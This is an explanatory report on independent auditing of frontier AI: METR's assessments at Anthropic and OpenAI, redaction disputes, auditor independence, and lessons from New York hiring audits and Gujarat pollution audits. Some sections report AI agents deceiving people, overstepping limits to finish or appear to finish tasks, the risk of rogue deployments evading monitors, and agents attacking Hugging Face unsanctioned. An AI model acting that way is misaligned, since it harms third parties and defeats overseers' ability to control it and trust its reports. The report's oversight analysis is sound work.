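Records are of little use to auditors without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

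Deeper access also creates risks for both sides. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that developers want to protect their systems, while evaluators want to keep their test questions secret. A developer that saw the questions could train its model to answer them. Developers also have some reason to worry about evaluators' security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

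### METR's pilot at four companies

METR tried a broader assessment between February 16 and March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential details METR could disclose. METR released the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May.

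The pilot examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR tested what the agents were capable of. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, has agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. Overall, the agents did best where progress was easy to check, and were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

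To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what the agent did to avoid detection. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts the number of incidents at 44. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

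To judge opportunity, METR assessed whether the companies' safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR also established from information about the models' architectures that none of the four companies' best models could do long serial reasoning without writing it down. An outsider could not have confirmed this by querying the models. The finding may not hold for long, as the dispute over the architecture of OpenAI's Astra showed six months later.

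METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face attack in July fits this assessment fairly well. The agents organised themselves and attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge, though this was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started them. They overstepped their limits because they were stuck on hard tasks, as METR had described. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot, but it was still running its hacking tests without reasoning monitors two months after METR published its warning.

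The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR also disclosed several limits:

- A company could leave without any public notice before it approved the release of its information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
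- METR mostly did not contest redactions unless they seemed important, partly because it depends on good relations with companies.
- It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

The right to leave silently is the most serious of these limits if assessments become regular. A company that expected a bad result could withdraw, and readers would see reports only on the companies that stayed. In a pilot with four large participants, a missing company would have been fairly easy to notice, but METR still could not have published that company's confidential evidence.

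### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had worked with METR before the pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, the company shared drafts of its own assessment, with and without redactions. In that kind of review, the evaluator checks the company's own argument.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic said evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited publication rights, and said it was in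 early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people, with company equipment and workspace | Six from Apollo; the other teams vary |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo's pilot |
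| Access | Similar to an employee's | Material needed for the agreed assessment |
| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | A particular focus for each assessor |
| Who sets the questions | METR, within that broad scope | OpenAI and the assessor agree the scope; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Redaction | Allowed for sensitive security, legal or proprietary information | Allowed for confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
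| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Both companies say they will not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gave more attention to Anthropic's power to require redactions. The redaction power matters more in practice, because a company has less need to block a conclusion if it can remove the evidence for it.

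OpenAI's arrangement is narrower but in some ways more specific. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on the incentives in training and another on the remaining claims. Someone with access only to the finished model could test the second claim, and perhaps part of the fourth, but would need the company's records for the first and third. The third is particularly hard to establish. A single clear case would disprove it, but finding none is reassuring only if the search was good enough to find one.

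Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had dismissed an alarm, for example, Apollo would need a record of the decision or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it makes decisions that nobody wrote down harder to report. This matters because one of the main unanswered questions about the Hugging Face attack is why staff let the tests continue.

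METR's work at OpenAI starts with the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can examine successive versions of the model, transcripts from training and records of flagged behaviour, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. The organisations have also provisionally agreed on a later assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still find and help fix serious faults, but a team that reports mainly to the developer provides less of an outside check.

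Mowshowitz welcomed all four agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI may extend the access after this first phase. For now, an assessor at OpenAI who notices something worrying outside the agreed subject has no clear right to pursue it.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The first major result of the deeper access at Anthropic concerned AI research. If AI models help build better models, progress may speed up, which would leave outsiders less time to find problems before the next model arrives. Anthropic covers this danger in its regular risk reports under the heading "Risks from automated R&D".

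METR had already criticised that part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The company had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

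For the new assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the company announced the embedded team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

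On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that most of the assessment team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference between the Anthropic and all-developer results could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress,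 or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. As a rough illustration, call the old rate of progress 1 and assume that the contributions simply add up:

- If the new rate is 2, AI has added 0.8 and other causes 0.2.
- If the new rate is 1.3, AI has added only 0.24.
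- If the new rate is 3, AI has added 1.6.

AI's contribution could therefore range from about a quarter of the old rate to more than one and a half times it, even if the 80% figure is right.

Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail anyway.

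METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

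The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to the threshold.

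Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced the decision, although the timing alone does not prove it. The change was to what Anthropic disclosed, and nothing in METR's terms could have required the company to slow its research.

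### The redacted evidence

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR acknowledged that readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

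Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would worsen the danger that METR was investigating.

Critics had expected disputes of this kind. Chiodo told Krywko that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Confidentiality can be a legitimate reason for a redaction or merely a convenient one, and only someone who has seen the missing evidence can tell which. METR has seen the missing evidence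 in Anthropic's case but did not endorse the company's reasoning.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

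Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason to keep commercial information from the public does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. The argument is strong because a parliamentary committee does not build competing models, although more readers would increase the risk of leaks. But Byrne's letter was a request and mentioned no penalty for refusing.

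### Friends, funders and a small staff

Even readers who trust METR's methods may doubt its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". The essay appeared in September, before METR published its findings on the acceleration at Anthropic.

Gyges objects mainly to social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Chiodo thinks embedding evaluators adds to the problem, because people who share an office and go for drinks on Fridays become reluctant to criticise one another. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

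METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict but does not remove it. METR's published criticisms are better evidence of its independence. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the August report understated the acceleration, and a fully captured evaluator would probably have said neither. Milder effects are harder to rule out, because METR admits that its relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested in the pilot, and readers cannot see the criticisms it decided not to make.

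A separate concern is whether METR is financially independent of AI companies. It accepts no payment from them for its assessments, and experience with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. But it does accept free use of their models, and Gyges points out that these are the main product the companies sell. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

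The free use is small compared with METR's budget. METR used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It depends on the companies more in practice than it does financially. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, note that METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for permission to process more text during that investigation. OpenAI eventually raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, but it could have slowed the work considerably by refusing.

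METR needs that much AI assistance partly because it is small. Gyges says METR has about 35 staff, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) found a shortage of qualified people across the field, and training more may take years. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

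Apollo Research says developers will always know more about their own training runs, but that detecting scheming (deliberate deception by a model in pursuit of its own aims) takes different skills. An outside organisation can build a team of these specialists to work with several companies. It can also read sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, which lets a developer support its claims without revealing trade secrets. The arrangement works only if outside reviews become normal practice, since one cooperative company would not justify the cost of the team.

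The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. That is a sensible limit for a team of six. METR cannot check everything Anthropic does, but it can investigate a few important questions thoroughly. If staff do not know which question comes next, they have a reason to keep all their records in order.

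### The comparison with bank examiners

In a September essay, Amodei pointed to a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic made a similar comparison in October. Like resident bank examiners, embedded evaluators see confidential records, get to know the institution over time and can notice problems between formal reviews.

The main difference is legal power. In the United States, the National Bank Act lets federal examiners investigate all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Under other laws, regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives.

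| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Comes from law | Comes from the company, which can withdraw it |
| Records | The bank must provide them | Anthropic could decline individual requests in the acceleration assessment |
| Interviews | Can be under oath | Staff cooperate voluntarily |
| Power to change practices | The regulator can issue binding orders | None |
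| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | METR publishes, subject to redaction |

Gyges overstates the role of bank regulators in writing that they will send employees to prison, because prosecutors and courts decide that. But Gyges is right that METR's staff know Anthropic could ask them to leave, whereas a bank cannot ask its regulators to leave. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic publicly, especially after it promised access so prominently. Declining more requests for data, or letting the arrangement lapse after a few years, would embarrass it less.

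METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) says audit findings can help civil society and citizen groups hold companies to account. Publication also informs investors, journalists and legislators, some of whom can put pressure on the company. But it is too slow for an emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached its production servers within about four days of OpenAI restarting its tests. An evaluator who had seen the danger could have warned OpenAI's staff but would have had no authority to stop the tests, and a published report would have come far too late.

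Supervisors with legal powers may not use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Resident examiners can also grow too close to the people they supervise, so a legal mandate would not by itself answer Edwards's objection.

Legislators could still give evaluators some of the access and powers that examiners have without making them government officials. Irwin describes a proposal in Massachusetts that would give independent verification organisations advance access to models and the power to question AI companies. A law could also require companies to let evaluators send their full findings to a regulator in confidence. Anthropic could then continue to keep its research methods from competitors, but METR would no longer be the only outsider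 able to judge whether the redactions were justified.

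## Audits required by law: hiring tools in New York and factories in Gujarat

New York City requires outside audits of automated hiring tools, and the Indian state of Gujarat requires them for polluting factories. Both places have faced problems that any compulsory audit of AI models would raise, such as how to tell whether an audit has taken place and whether the auditor is honest, although neither kind of audit looks for misalignment. Both let the audited organisation choose and pay its auditor, and researchers in Gujarat measured the effects of changing this arrangement.

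### What New York requires

New York's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors do not count as independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also may not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer hires the auditor, sometimes through the vendor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to please the client.

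The main calculation is simple. The auditor works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then compares the groups using an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool moves 80 men and 60 women forward. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this calculation by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

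Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The tool in the example has a ratio below 0.8, but would reach 0.8 if it moved just four more women forward.

The ratio is unstable for small groups. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish the group's size and selection rate. In this example, an auditor could leave out the ratio for Native American women, which is the only one below 0.8.

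Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates and the impact ratios. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that job seekers would avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then demand better tools.

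### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might, looking through its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes, which brought in two more audits.

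They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had posted both. The documents were also hard to find and understand. Some were in website footers or among unrelated legal notices, and none of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The missing audits don't prove that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might give the tool's score less weight than some other factor, in which case the law doesn't cover it. It might have sent notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students did not look. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have received a bad result and decided to hide it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which of these explanations applies.

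Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Coverage depends partly on how much their managers rely on the score, so two employers can use the same software and only one may have to audit it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other jobs, such as warehouse or restaurant work. But a later search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by early November 2024. Their 44 reports covered about 2% of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue.

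### The audits that employers kept to themselves

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed it before the study began.

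Selective publication can make hiring tools look better than they are. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and find that 40 have impact ratios below four-fifths. If employers publish half of the good audits and 5% of the bad ones, the public sees 30 good audits and 2 bad ones. About 94% of the published audits are good, compared with 60% of all audits.

Employers had a financial reason not to publish bad results. The highest penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 × 365, or $547,500 a year, and an employer pays it only if the city finds out. A published ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer much more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that not publishing is less risky. They discuss a "safe harbour", which would legally protect employers that disclose bad results, as one way to change this.

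The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

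### What the state's review found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff tried to complain through the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their test calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes one caller who was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

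DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence and the data used. DCWP had not followed its own formal procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had offered expertise that DCWP lacked. The reviews also could not have caught an employer that had published nothing, because all 32 companies had published audits.

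Sources disagree about how much DCWP could have done about those employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's review concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely attempts it.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect employers to face more scrutiny, though their firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

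DCWP appears to have become tougher in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, describes more funding, more staff and a more aggressive approach under DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine. That should help with complaints and with checking published audits. But to deal with null compliance, DCWP would have to go to employers that have published nothing and ask what software they use.

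### The ordinary audit system in Gujarat

New York's experience suggests that auditors' clients hide bad results, but it can't show whether auditors also change their results to please clients. Testing that requires checking the auditors' work and comparing auditors who depend on their clients with auditors who don't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with Gujarat's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their experiment didn't involve AI, but it is useful here because it measures the effect of auditor independence. The AI industry has too few leading developers for a similar experiment.

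Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently were not taking all the measurements.

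### The experiment

The sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
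- **Repeat checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, usually within a couple of weeks. They checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter only 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories in the ordinary system, to compare audits with independent readings in both groups. The results for one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, show how auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings just within the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

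| | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for this pollutant, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%.

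The difference came from the auditors' incentives, not from the reform attracting more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reform.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear change. The 0.21 figure partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

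The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest ones. The regulator's penalties explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where owners had reason to fear the regulator's response.

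The researchers tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself, but the researchers hadn't randomised that part. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have found ways to bribe the people doing the repeat checks.

### What carries over to AI audits

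AI companies do not pay METR for its assessments, which avoids one of the conflicts of interest in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR, and OpenAI chose its four assessors. The Gujarat reform changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, so it does not show that changing payment alone would be enough. A regulator could change both by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a levy on the industry.

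Purely random assignment would work less well for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all did much the same job. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might send an expert in hacking to investigate deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they would with an AI company that has thousands of staff and its own software.

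Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model for a second team to test months later. However, both teams may be misled in the same way. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so the repeat visits were unannounced. An AI model that recognises a test creates a similar problem, but keeping the date from the company doesn't help if the model can detect the test from its contents. The closest equivalent to a surprise visit is probably a search of records from the model's real work.

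The main lesson from New York is that nobody can count violations of a law if companies can decide privately that it doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose and publishing every audit in one place. Lawmakers could do something similar for advanced AI models by requiring each large developer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one. Failing to file would then be a violation. This would be easier to enforce than New York's law because there are few such developers and everyone knows who they are. But outsiders don't know which models these companies use internally, so a developer could still leave one out unless someone had the right to check.

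The biggest difference is in what auditors measure. The legal limit for particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor and a checker measured the same chimney with the same method, so repeated large gaps between their readings probably meant that somebody was cheating. Misalignment has no such unit or agreed limit. If one evaluator finds deception in 2% of conversations and another finds it in 10%, they may have written different scenarios. A regulator would struggle to tell a dishonest evaluator from an unlucky one, so it could not easily base pay on accuracy.

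The impact ratio is somewhere in between. People can agree on how to calculate it, but it covers only one kind of harm. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.0 and be useless to the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even with a fixed formula, New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because the law puts the duty on employers, while vendors usually hold the software and its training data.

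A regulator could partly make up for the lack of a measure by testing the evaluators instead. It could periodically run auditing games, using models with and without planted flaws, and license or pay evaluators according to how well they did. A good score would be only a minimum standard, since real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. An evaluator who works inside a developer would also know which model was the real one, so the games would test skill better than honesty.

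## A voluntary accord and binding rules in Washington, Brussels and the states

New York City and Gujarat made audits compulsory, and both learned that an audit is of little use if nobody checks whether it took place or whether the auditor told the truth. For the most capable AI models, the US government has so far relied mainly on companies' promises, while the European Union, California and New York State have passed laws. Premise 5 was that technical measures strengthen law but do not replace it. Events on September 29, 2026 tested this unusually directly, when the White House announced a voluntary agreement on audits within hours of a senator blocking a bill for compulsory reviews.

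### Four layers of control and no penalty

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have four layers of controls and auditing:

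1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and in use. It also tries to keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

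These measures are sensible and address real failures. The second layer should reveal gaps like the one in July, when OpenAI had reasoning monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The fourth layer could help when executives ignore a warning. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored one.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties. The auditors report to the company's own board, not to a regulator or the public. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and when reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)).

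The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the accord's measures into laws or regulations over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

The White House has since put some pressure on the companies to follow through. Its SI Force set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That leaves little time to find qualified people, given the shortage of evaluators.

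### The bill that failed on the same day

Earlier on September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

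The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

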